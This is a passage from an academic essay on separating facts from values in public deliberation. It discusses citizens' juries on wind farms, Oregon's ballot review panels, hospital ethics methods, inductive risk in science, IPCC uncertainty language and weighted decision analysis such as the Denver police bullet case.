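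The guide is more convincing on the practical difficulties. Jurors responded strongly to anecdotes and emotionally compelling stories, though their own discussions focused mostly on facts. Conflicting claims puzzled them and could distract them from their task. The organisers had not checked the evidence in advance, and when they asked for slides before the event, none of the witnesses sent any. Three witnesses later said the organisers should have screened it. Roberts and colleagues prefer to open the evidence to scrutiny, for instance by streaming the sessions so outside experts can notice errors.

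Recruitment limits what any of these reforms can achieve. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, all of them men. They chose one from the project's own supervisory board because nobody else was available. Most of the witnesses said they probably wouldn't do it again, while 97% of the jurors said they would take part in a similar process. If organisers demand two talks, references and slides in advance from unpaid volunteers, they may have even fewer people to choose from.

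### What the jurors did with the evidence

The juries were asked how to decide about wind farms, and many of their principles were about people's need for clear and trustworthy information. According to Roberts and Escobar, this reflected how hard the jurors had found it to make sense of competing claims.

The transcripts of the second day show that the jurors handled health and the environment differently from economics. On health and the environment, they tended to ask for unbiased facts from independent scientists, without discussing how they would recognise them. One group in Aberfeldy tried to work out whether wind farms make neighbours ill. Its members agreed only that nobody had proved it, and some still suspected it was true. On economics, the jurors questioned the figures and connected them with what they knew. A group in Helensburgh wanted household bills to show what wind power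 had cost and saved each customer. In Aberfeldy, one juror argued that if most of the town opposed a wind farm, the council or government should not build it merely because it would make money.

The jurors hoped that experts would settle whether turbines make people ill. This need not count as a failure to deliberate, because the question is factual and it was reasonable to want a reliable answer from someone qualified. The evidence phase had not given them one, and they needed an epidemiologist more than further discussion. Opponents of wind farms had told them about harm to health and wildlife, but the witnesses on the other side had presented nothing about these local effects, and the jurors had asked relatively few questions about them.

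The discussions of money were livelier partly because they were less purely factual. The juror in Aberfeldy was saying how much a wind farm's income should count against the wishes of the people who live there, which no economist could have settled. The juror was not disputing how much the wind farm would earn.

### Which claims citizens accept as facts

In *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, Rountree (2021) looked more closely at how citizens decide which claims to believe, using recordings and transcripts of two panels in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. In this procedure, 24 randomly selected citizens spend five days examining a measure on which the state is about to vote. They write a one-page statement listing their key findings and arguments for and against the measure, which the state sends to every registered voter's household. So the panels separate facts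 from arguments in their conclusions as well as in their programme, at least formally.

The panels met in 2012. One considered a measure to allow privately owned casinos, and the other a measure to spend certain surplus corporate taxes on schools instead of returning them to companies. Both heard from teams of advocates and from "background presenters", whom the organisers treated as less biased. On the first day, the panellists practised on an invented dispute about demolishing a courthouse and listed qualities of good evidence, such as being relevant, neutral and up to date.

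Once the main work began, the panellists cared far more about whether they could verify a claim than about the other qualities on these lists. This usually meant that the claim had a definite source or document behind it, though they didn't always check the source. When someone challenged the claim that the tax measure would not affect businesses, others defended it because it came from a named economic institute, which for one of them made it "factual". The demand for documents worked well on the casino panel, which heard that Oregon had promised its Native American tribes not to permit private casinos. The panellists asked to see the agreement, read it and concluded that it contained no such promise, although the tribes' advocates objected.

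Bias mattered less than one might expect, given that both panels began by listing objectivity or lack of bias as important. The tax panel agreed that a witness from the teachers' association would be biased but wanted to call her anyway, because she knew about school budgets. The people who know most about a state ballot measure have often taken a side, so a rule that only neutral people may present facts could have left the panel without an answer.

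The panels had much more trouble with predictions. In the casino dispute, each side's economist gave a different forecast, and the panellists had no way to choose between them. Their first key finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term impact. The panellists also changed a statement that private casinos "would" reduce the tribes' gaming revenue to say that the casinos "could" reduce it. The new wording is safer but, like the vague claims in the power line dispute, gives voters very little information.

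In another key finding, the panel reported that the state lottery receives about 65 cents of every dollar of revenue from its own video terminals but would receive 25 cents of every dollar from private casinos. Anyone can check those figures, but voters want to know whether the lottery would lose money overall, which depends on how many gamblers would move from the terminals to the casinos. For the lottery to break even, the casinos would need to take in about 2.6 times as much as the terminals lost. A panellist had suggested including a figure of this kind, but the panel left it out because it relied on an assumption about how people would behave.

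Rountree thinks the demand for verification raised the standard of evidence but may have led the panellists away from complex questions of cause and effect. That seems right, and avoiding those questions is a particular problem in a separate phase for facts. A decision nearly always depends on predictions, while the easiest facts to agree on are about documents and present-day numbers. A panel can finish its factual work with a list of true statements and still not know what will happen if the measure passes.

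In one discussion about gambling addiction, a panellist suggested a better response. He pointed out that an expert witness knew of no research showing that casinos increase addiction, and that Oregon already had gambling machines, so he wanted the panel to treat the claim as unsupported. The others were not persuaded, but his approach would have told voters more than another "could" statement, because it would have shown them which side had failed to produce evidence.

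### Moral case deliberation in hospitals

Doctors and nurses sometimes use a much shorter version of the same sequence. In moral case deliberation, the staff of a hospital or nursing home discuss a difficult case with a facilitator. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has almost stopped eating. Her daughter wants her to have a feeding tube, and several nurses think this would be wrong.

The Nijmegen method, from the Dutch city of that name, takes the staff through four steps:

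1. Problem. They state the moral question, in this case whether to insert the tube.
2. Facts. They collect the medical facts, such as what a tube would do for her, and the nursing facts, such as how she behaves at meals. They also ask what she used to value, what her family is like, and whether the home has enough staff to feed her by hand.
3. Evaluation. They consider her well-being, her autonomy and their own responsibilities.
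4. Decision. They choose a course of action, give their reasons and note what would make them reconsider.

Putting the woman's values among the facts fits the separation rule. "She always said that she never wanted to be kept alive by a machine" is a factual premise, which her daughter or her old letters might confirm. Whether the staff should follow that wish now is a question of value for the third step.

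Ethicists in Amsterdam developed a different procedure, called the dilemma method. The person who brings the case states two options and the harm each would cause. The others ask questions until they can imagine themselves in that person's position. They then make a table of what each person involved values and the rules of action that follow, so the daughter's row might contain "care" and "never let your mother go hungry". After looking for alternatives, each participant writes down what he or she would do and why, and the group compares the answers. The facts come up mainly in the questions, and what people ask depends on the dilemma.

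Guy Widdershoven, Bert Molewijk and other defenders of this approach draw on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. They think that people understand a situation through what matters to them, so a group can't first assemble neutral facts and then add its values. The case of the woman with dementia shows why this is plausible. A nurse may say that the woman is refusing food, her daughter that she has forgotten how to eat, and a doctor that she has a swallowing disorder. The first description suggests respecting her refusal, the second helping her to eat, and the third treating the disorder. If the facilitator writes "refuses food" on the board during the second step, the group has moved towards a decision before it reaches the third step.

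The facilitator could instead write that she turns her head away and keeps her mouth closed at most meals. Everyone can accept that, but it leaves out whether she means to refuse, which is what the staff most need to know. They will have to interpret her behaviour, and people with different values may well interpret it differently. The hermeneutic objection is therefore strong when the disputed fact is what somebody's behaviour means. It is much weaker when the question is whether a feeding tube would prolong her life. People's values might make them reluctant to believe the answer, but researchers can find it by comparing patients with and without tubes.

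The two methods are also more alike than the philosophical dispute suggests. Both begin with the moral problem, so people know why they need the facts before they gather them. A group using the Nijmegen method can return to the second step to correct a loaded description if someone objects to it in the third. The separate step for facts adds a point at which somebody has to ask whether the doctors have checked for a swallowing disorder. Without it, a group might discuss autonomy for an hour without finding out.

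### Separate and mixed formats

None of this research compares a separate phase for facts with a mixed discussion. The three Scottish juries all followed one design, as did the two panels in Oregon. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found, as in Scotland, that opinions changed more while jurors were receiving information than during the formal discussion. They suggested that people begin to deliberate in their heads as they listen. If so, many members will already be weighing values during the phase scheduled for facts.

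In 2003, Norbert Steinkamp and Bert Gordijn compared the Nijmegen method with a hermeneutic approach and two others, but only by analysing the methods. They concluded that different methods suit different problems. Evaluations of moral case deliberation rely mainly on what staff report afterwards, for example that they understand their colleagues better. These reports are useful, but people might say the same after any well-run conversation.

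A proper trial would assign groups at random to the two formats and give them the same witnesses and number of hours. Researchers could then test what the members had learned, and whether they could say which of their disagreements a new finding might resolve. They would need many groups, because people in the same group influence one another. In Scotland, one of three juries ended up with distinctly stronger views than the other two, although all three followed the same programme, so a comparison of two or three juries would show very little. Citizens' juries are probably too expensive for this. Hospital teams that already hold moral case deliberations would be easier to study, since a meeting takes an hour or two and a hospital can hold dozens in a year.

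## How much certainty is enough to call something a fact

Jurors in Aberfeldy agreed that nobody had proved that wind farms make their neighbours ill. That left open how much evidence would count as proof. No study makes such a claim completely certain, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (Douglas, 2009) describes American disputes of the 1990s over "sound science" and "junk science". Both sides trusted science in general, but they disagreed about how much evidence the government needed before it regulated a chemical. People in such a dispute can agree on what every study found and still disagree about whether the findings establish a fact.

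### Rudner's argument

Richard Rudner explained in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* why values come into this decision:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be, morally, to be wrong.
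5. So scientists make value judgments in their work as scientists.

A company testing a drug sample for a poisonous ingredient should be much surer of the result than a company testing a sample of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

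Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were weaker than this one. Scientists use values to choose what to study, but a critic can reply that the choice comes before the research. Scientists also have personal biases, but they can treat these as faults and try to remove them. Even an unbiased scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis.

### Deriving the threshold

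Suppose a panel has to decide whether to ban wind turbines within two kilometres of houses. The disputed claim is that turbines make people who live that close ill. If the claim is false and the panel imposes the ban, the region loses wind power with no health benefit. C1 is the loss from this false alarm. If the claim is true and the panel doesn't impose the ban, people become ill. C2 is the loss from this missed harm. Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than if the panel had made the right decision in the same circumstances.

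Let p be the probability that the claim is true. The expected cost of the ban is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of having no ban is p × C2. The ban is better when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the panel should impose the ban when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This is the expected utility rule applied to two options. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so losses of 100 and 900 give the same threshold as losses of 1 and 9.

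Suppose two panels hear from the same epidemiologists that p is 0.3. The first panel thinks a missed harm would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. With C1 = 1 and C2 = 9, its threshold is 0.1, so it should impose the ban. The second panel thinks a false alarm would be nine times as bad, so its threshold is 0.9 and it should not impose the ban. If each panel has to give its view of the facts in one sentence, the first may report that turbines make people ill and the second that they don't. Someone who read both reports would naturally think the panels had seen different evidence.

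But the first panel shouldn't call the claim a fact, because at 0.3 it is more likely to be false than true. The panel should report that nobody knows whether turbines make people ill, but that the risk is large enough to justify a ban. The formula gives a threshold for acting on a claim, and people often act on claims they don't believe, as most people do when they insure their houses against fire.

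### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this distinction between accepting a claim and acting on it to challenge Rudner's conclusion. He agreed that scientists would have to make value judgments if their job were to accept hypotheses, but he concluded that it was not their job. In his view, scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence and leave the decision to others.

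Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The tests may make a vet sure enough to vaccinate a pet monkey without making a doctor sure enough to vaccinate a child. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, it will give the wrong answer to one of them. Using the doctor's standard for everyone would be too strict for the vet. If the laboratory instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, each of them can apply a different threshold. He thought the problem was even worse for scientific laws, because people use them in so many decisions where mistakes have different consequences.

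This would also let both panels report that the probability of harm is 0.3 and then explain why they disagree about the ban.

Rudner had already answered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He presumably meant that someone can be 30% confident of a claim without accepting a second claim about how confident to be. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his account bears no resemblance to ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

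Jeffrey's reply is more plausible for what an expert privately thinks than for what she tells a panel. Before announcing a probability of 0.3, an epidemiologist has to decide that certain studies are sound, her statistical model is reasonable, and 0.3 is a better answer than 0.2 or "I don't know". Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that estimates of error move the value judgment into the choices behind those estimates, where it is harder to see and discuss.

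How much this matters depends on the panel's threshold. Suppose the epidemiologist could reasonably have chosen any figure from 0.2 to 0.4. A panel with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9 would make the same decision whichever she chose, but the decision of a panel with a threshold of 0.25 could depend on her choice. Rudner's regress is a practical problem only when the threshold falls within the range an expert could reasonably give. The expert can't tell whether it does unless somebody tells her the threshold, but she can report the whole range.

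### Choices made earlier in the research

Rudner and Jeffrey both wrote about the end of an investigation. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the industrial pollutant dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

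Pathologists examined the same slides again in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced three different sets of tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not readily agree, so they voted, and they described a majority of four as a consensus. Maine weakened its water-quality standard after the 1990 examination.

Some invented numbers show how much a rule about borderline slides could matter. Suppose that 10 of the 50 rats on a high dose clearly have tumours and another 8 are borderline, while among 50 undosed rats one clearly has tumours and one is borderline. If the pathologists count every borderline slide as a tumour, the rates are 36% and 4%, a difference of 32 percentage points. If they count none, the rates are 20% and 2%, a difference of 18 points. Counting them all makes it more likely that the government will regulate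 dioxin too strictly, and counting none makes it more likely that people will get cancer because regulation is too weak.

The usual safeguard is to hide from the pathologists which rats received the chemical. It wouldn't have worked fully here, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, and most of the borderline slides came from those groups.

The groups of about 50 rats were also too small to reliably detect a small increase in cancer. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more liver tumours than the undosed rats, and some scientists inferred that there is a dose below which dioxin is safe. But if the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no extra cancers in a group of 50. Researchers could detect more real effects by using a weaker standard of statistical significance, but they would also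 raise more false alarms. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

Scientists can't always put a number on the uncertainty that such choices introduce. Researchers who study the causes of disease often use death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Douglas notes that the error rates for these cancers are not well known, so the researchers can't include them in a margin of error, and better records are expensive or hard to find.

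### Direct and indirect roles for values

Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in science. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses to test dioxin on people without their consent. Douglas accepts this role in choosing problems, limiting methods and deciding how to use the results. In an indirect role, a value only helps to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. She allows values only this indirect role when scientists judge what the evidence shows, so a scientist's politics are not a reason to believe a claim.

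On this view, a pathologist is allowed to count a borderline slide as a tumour because she thinks missing a cause of cancer would be worse than raising a false alarm. But she is not allowed to count a clearly healthy slide as a tumour just because she wants the government to ban dioxin. The first influence, which is indirect, shrinks as the evidence improves and would disappear if no slides were borderline.

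Other people can't easily tell which role a value has played. A pathologist working for a paper company might count every borderline slide as healthy because he sincerely thinks overregulation is the worse error. Or he might see what his employer hopes he will see, and report the same number of tumours.

Douglas thinks that scientists have a duty to consider the consequences of their errors. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she compares an expert to someone who shouts "Fire!" in a building. A false alarm can injure people in the rush to get out, and a late alarm can kill them. We would blame a person who shouted or stayed silent without thinking about these risks, and she sees no reason to excuse scientists from the same responsibility.

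The objection most relevant to the separation rule is that nobody elected the scientists, as Roussos (2023) puts it in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* when setting out the democratic case for neutral advisers. A citizens' panel that receives only the final tumour counts has accepted the pathologists' view about which error is worse, although the panel was supposed to make the value judgments. Douglas is probably right that a responsible scientist has to think about errors. But that doesn't mean she should use her own view of how bad they are if she could ask the panel for its view, or show it how the result depends on that judgment.

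### Hedging the findings

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks scientists can avoid these value judgments by being more careful about what they claim. He grants that Rudner and Douglas have a strong argument if scientists must answer policy questions with plain claims such as "dioxin causes cancer" or "dioxin does not cause cancer". But scientists can also make hedged claims. They can give a range, repeat the analysis with several models or levels of significance, say only that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a given assumption. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require them to put a probability on everything.

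Betz wants scientists to keep weakening a claim until it is as well supported as facts that nobody questions in practice, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. Douglas had objected that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, so a scientist must still decide whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that this is true of some hedged claims but not all. For example, if scientists say they understand a process too poorly to predict it, there may be no serious doubt that they are right.

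In the invented dioxin example, the pathologists could report that between 10 and 18 of the 50 rats had tumours, depending on how one counts the borderline slides. They would still have to decide which slides were borderline, and might disagree about a few. But they would no longer have to weigh the risk of overregulation against the risk of cancer on the panel's behalf.

Hedging also makes findings less useful. "It is possible that wind turbines make people ill" is nearly certain to be true, given how little anyone knows, but a panel learns almost nothing from it. The Oregon panel had this problem when it told voters that private casinos "could" reduce the tribes' revenue. Betz acknowledges the worry that policymakers might ignore very cautious advice or make worse decisions because of it. He says the philosophers who raise this worry, Carl Cranor and Kevin Elliott, don't provide detailed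 evidence for it, but he thinks it needs investigation.

The loss depends on how wide the range is and where the panel's threshold falls. If the experts can say only that the probability of illness lies between 0 and 1, no panel learns anything from them.

### The climate panel's uncertainty language

Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The guidance note for authors of its fifth assessment report distinguishes six states of knowledge and suggests what kind of statement fits each. The table applies them to an invented question about how much heavier a valley's worst rainstorms will be in 2100.

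| What scientists know | What they might report |
|---|---|
| They understand the process poorly | "We can't say how the storms will change" |
| The direction of the change | "The storms will get heavier" |
| The order of magnitude | "The increase will be nearer 10% than 1% or 100%" |
| A range | "The increase will be between 5% and 25%" |
| The probability of an outcome | "There is a 70% chance of an increase above 10%" |
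| A full probability distribution | A curve that gives the chance of every size of increase |

As Betz reads the note, if experts can't agree on an entry, they should move up the table to a less informative one. For example, those who can't agree on a range should try to give an order of magnitude.

The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings, a practice known as calibrated uncertainty language. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2021 the IPCC reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would *likely* warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run, and *very likely* by 2 to 5°C. The second range has a higher probability because it is wider. A government planning flood defences can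 choose between the ranges according to how serious an error would be.

This practice answers Rudner's first premise, that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. The authors don't have to decide whether the Earth *will* warm by at least 2.5°C, so they don't have to judge how bad it would be to get that wrong. It is a much weaker answer to Douglas's point about earlier choices, because somebody still had to choose the models and data behind the ranges.

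An author using the scale who thinks the probability is somewhere between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to write "likely", and she may reasonably ask which mistake would be worse. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form advisers have to use to communicate their results.

Betz doesn't claim that the reports always follow the guidance, but their authors do seem to share its aim. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they treated value-free science as a guiding ideal, both when they advised policymakers and when they spoke in public. Interviews can show what the scientists were trying to do, but not how often values influenced their choices without their noticing.

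### Rules a panel could adopt

A small panel has an advantage over the IPCC because its experts can find out who will use their findings, and for what. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, holds that the argument from inductive risk doesn't apply to scientists' communication with the public, which values should not influence. A panel on wind turbines has one decision to make, whereas members of the public, like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, have different decisions to make, so no single threshold would suit them all.

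The simplest rule is for experts to give the panel a probability or a range, with the main reasons for the uncertainty, and to avoid the word "fact" for anything a well-informed critic would still dispute. Each member can then compare the range with her own threshold for acting, so members need not agree on a threshold. If the probability of illness is between 0.6 and 0.8, everyone whose threshold is below 0.6 will favour the ban.

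Experts can't give a range for every small choice, because the report would be too long to read. For choices that could change the result, they should state in a sentence or two the rule they used and what would have happened under the main alternative, as in "we counted borderline slides as tumours; otherwise the figure would be 10". This fits Rudner's idea of objectivity, that scientists should be precise about the value judgments in their work instead of pretending there are none.

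When experts must give a yes-or-no answer, the panel can choose the threshold for them. The chair might ask members how many needless bans they would accept to prevent one missed harm of this kind. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 0.1, and an answer of one gives 0.5. Members will find the question difficult, and their answers may depend on how the chair words it. They should answer before they hear the results, so that nobody picks a threshold to get a particular decision.

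Douglas doubts that outsiders can take over such judgments from scientists. They would have to consider the consequences of errors while the research was going on, and she thinks the drawbacks of this outweigh the benefits. A citizens' panel can still choose a general rule for borderline cases in advance, though it can't discuss every slide with the pathologists. If an unexpected ambiguity comes up, the pathologists can report the result both ways.

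The threshold formula also assumes that there are only two options. A panel on wind turbines might be able to allow a few turbines, spend a year measuring how well the neighbours sleep, and then decide about the rest. It would have to compare the expected losses of all three options, and a trial might be the best choice for both the panel with a threshold of 0.1 and the panel with a threshold of 0.9.

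## Combining expert ratings with value weights

A panel that is judging a single claim, such as whether wind turbines make people ill, can compare a probability with a threshold. But most decisions involve several considerations at once, and somebody has to add them up. Policy analysts usually do this with a weighted sum:

S(a) = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ(a)

Experts rate each option a on each consideration i. This factual rating, rᵢ(a), commonly runs from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The people who have to decide set the value weights wᵢ, which measure how much each consideration counts relative to the others and add up to 1. The analyst recommends the option with the highest weighted total.

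Suppose a village can run a new power line overhead across the farms or bury it beside the road. The ratings below are invented. A higher rating is always better, so a cheap option gets a high rating for cost.

| | Cost | Farmland | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead line | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Buried cable | 30 | 90 | 60 |

If the village gives cost a weight of 0.5, farmland 0.3 and reliability 0.2, the overhead line scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 61. The buried cable scores 54. Either a change of values or a change in the facts can reverse the result:

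| What changes | Weights (cost, farmland, reliability) | Overhead | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 61 | 54 |
| Only the weights | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 47 | 66 |
| Only the buried cable's cost rating, from 30 to 50 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 61 | 64 |

The village might prefer the buried cable because people now care more about farmland, or because engineers have found a cheaper way to dig. Anyone who sees the weights and ratings can tell which happened.

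The ratings aren't purely factual, though. Engineers can report what a cable costs in pounds, but converting pounds into points requires a view about how bad it is to spend them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) explain in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that a rating of 50 means something is halfway in value between the worst and the best, which engineers have no special authority to judge. It is safest for experts to supply the measurements and for the people who set the weights to approve the conversion.

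### The Denver bullets

The best-known attempt to settle a public dispute this way concerned police ammunition. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets because it thought they had too little "stopping effectiveness" and a wounded person might still fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supporters claimed flattened on impact and would therefore penetrate less, stop people more effectively and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries.

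The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Most of the argument was about whether particular bullets were good or bad. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought the officials and experts had taken on each other's jobs. Officials were entitled to say what a police bullet should achieve, but they were arguing about what a bullet does to a body, which was the experts' subject. The experts were recommending bullets, which requires a view about how much injury to a suspect is acceptable to protect an officer.

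Hammond and Adelman began by finding out from the policymakers what mattered to them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, lists the three considerations that emerged:

- Stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire.
- The probability of serious injury.
- The probability of harm to bystanders.

The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each consideration, without having to say which bullet was best. Their ratings showed that a bullet could be better at stopping people without being more injurious, which the argument over particular bullets had obscured. Stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, whereas injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated.

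The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three considerations equally. They combined these weights with the ratings and found a bullet that was more effective at stopping people than the standard one, less likely to injure them and less of a threat to bystanders. According to Dawes, it was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had asked for. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

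### Adelman's lessons

In 1988 Adelman drew five lessons from this study and similar ones, which Dhami and Mumpower summarise:

1. Social policies involve value judgments, factual judgments, and evaluative judgments that combine the two in a decision.
2. Policymakers should be responsible for the value judgments and technical experts for the factual ones.
3. Methods exist for modelling both kinds of judgment with numbers.
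4. Analysts can and should combine the two by analytical methods, so that people can compare the options systematically.
5. Feedback about their own judgments can show people what those judgments imply.

People often can't say how they weigh things, but an analyst can show someone many cases, ask for an overall judgment of each, and calculate the weights that best fit the answers. Adelman, Stewart and Hammond (1975), in *A case history of the application of social judgment theory*, used computer graphics to show differences in how people weighed things while helping an agency form a policy. They thought discussion alone often fails because people can't describe their own thinking accurately.

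Experiments that Dhami and Mumpower describe support the use of explicit weights. Researchers paired people who judged the same cases by different rules and asked each pair to agree on answers. Over a series of cases their rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing, more because they applied the new rules inconsistently than because their rules still differed. A formula applies the same weights every time, so it would at least remove the disagreement caused by inconsistency.

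Adelman's second lesson covers who should supply the values and the facts, but not who should make the evaluative judgment that combines them. An analyst who uses a weighted sum has already made part of that judgment, because addition lets a good rating on one consideration make up for a bad rating on another. A villager who thinks no saving could justify taking a farm by force can't express this with any ordinary weight, so she needs a rule that excludes such options before anyone adds the ratings.

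### How much the equal weights mattered

Choosing equal weights still takes a side, because it means judging that the three considerations matter equally. In Denver, the analysts proposed equal weights, although under Adelman's second lesson, that judgment belongs to policymakers. The city accepted the proposal, so nobody imposed the weights.

The weights were also less equal than they looked. The experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving each consideration a third of the weight therefore came close to giving two thirds to avoiding harm and one third to stopping effectiveness. The ratings in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in the study:

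| | Stopping | Avoiding injury | Safety of bystanders | Total with equal thirds | Total with half on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bullet | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Bullet the police wanted | 90 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Compromise bullet | 55 | 75 | 75 | 68.3 | 65 |

In the last column, stopping effectiveness has a weight of a half and the other two considerations have a quarter each. Equal weighting would give this result if the policymakers had listed those two as a single consideration, "harm". With these weights, the police would get the bullet they wanted. The real ratings may not have been this close, but a group that adopts equal weights should check whether its list counts anything twice.

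The compromise bullet rates better than the standard one on every consideration in the table, as the adopted bullet did in Denver. Any set of positive weights would favour it over the standard bullet, so the experts' ratings were enough to decide between the two. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were unbeaten, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping and harm and better on at least one. The city would have chosen one of those eight whatever weights it used.

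But it still had to choose among the eight. Dawes generally didn't worry much about this kind of choice, because equal weights had often worked very well. In one study, 80 graduate students tried to predict other students' grades from ten measures such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while a formula that weighted the ten measures equally achieved 0.60. He thought that knowing which variables to include was usually more important than getting the weights right.

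That evidence doesn't transfer well to the eight bullets, because anyone can check a student's grades but no later event could show that a city gave injury the correct weight. Dawes also says that weights matter little as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank most options similarly. But if Y falls by one whenever X rises by one, the two totals rank the options in opposite orders. For any two of the eight bullets, the one that stopped people better was also more harmful, since otherwise it would have been the better choice under any weights. So the weights can matter a great deal once the options that are worse under any weights have been removed.

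The three considerations (stopping, injury and bystanders) also left out some concerns. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal report of the period, mentions the argument that international rules prohibit the new bullets in warfare. Supporters replied that the traditional police bullet broke the same rules. Whether police should use ammunition that armies may not use is a reasonable question, but none of the three considerations covers it. Some of the minority groups may also have cared more about when the police shoot than about which bullets they use, a concern that no choice of bullet could have addressed.

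The method's contribution to the settlement is also hard to judge. Denver is one case, and there was no similar city where officials looked for a compromise without weights and ratings. A respected outsider who proposed a less injurious bullet might have succeeded without the method. Hammond and Adelman themselves reported that all the parties accepted the bullet, and acceptance doesn't show that fewer people were badly hurt afterwards. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in *Psychological Science*, gives four examples of how explicit methods can prevent unnecessary disputes, but they were chosen to illustrate the methods and don't show how often the methods fail.

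The strongest evidence from Denver is on a narrower point. Having the experts rate each effect separately revealed that a bullet could do better on all three considerations, which months of argument about whether to allow hollow-points had not.

### Why a weight needs a range

The ratings for the power line ran from 0 to 100, but nobody said what either end of the scale stood for, so the weights are ambiguous. If someone says that cost is twice as important as farmland, it matters whether she is thinking of a cost difference of £30 million or £3 million.

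Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt illustrate the problem with the example of someone looking for a flat. She thinks a cut in rent from $300 to $280 is worth as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. Suppose the rent cut is worth 10 points on the rating scales and the shorter journey 50. For the two changes to count equally, rent must have five times the weight of distance. But if all the flats on offer are between 5 and 15 miles from her work, the difference between 15 and 5 miles covers the whole distance scale and is worth 100 points. Rent then needs ten times the weight of distance, even though her preferences haven't changed.

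The same thing could have happened in Denver if the analysts had set each scale to run from the worst bullet on the list to the best. Adding one bullet far more destructive than the rest would have stretched the injury scale and shrunk the differences between the other bullets' injury scores. Equal weights would then have given those differences less influence, even though nobody's values had changed.

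### Swing weighting

The usual solution is swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to move from the worst available level to the best on each consideration. In an example limited to cost and farmland, the overhead line would cost £10 million and take 50 hectares of farmland, and the buried cable would cost £40 million and take 5 hectares.

1. The experts report the worst and best figures for each consideration. Here the swings are £30 million and 45 hectares.
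2. The officials imagine an option with the worst figure on everything, a line that costs £40 million and takes 50 hectares. They say which figure they would most like to move from worst to best. They choose cost, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. They compare the other swing with it. They think that saving 45 hectares would be half as valuable as saving £30 million, so it gets 50.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 150, which gives weights of 0.67 for cost and 0.33 for farmland.

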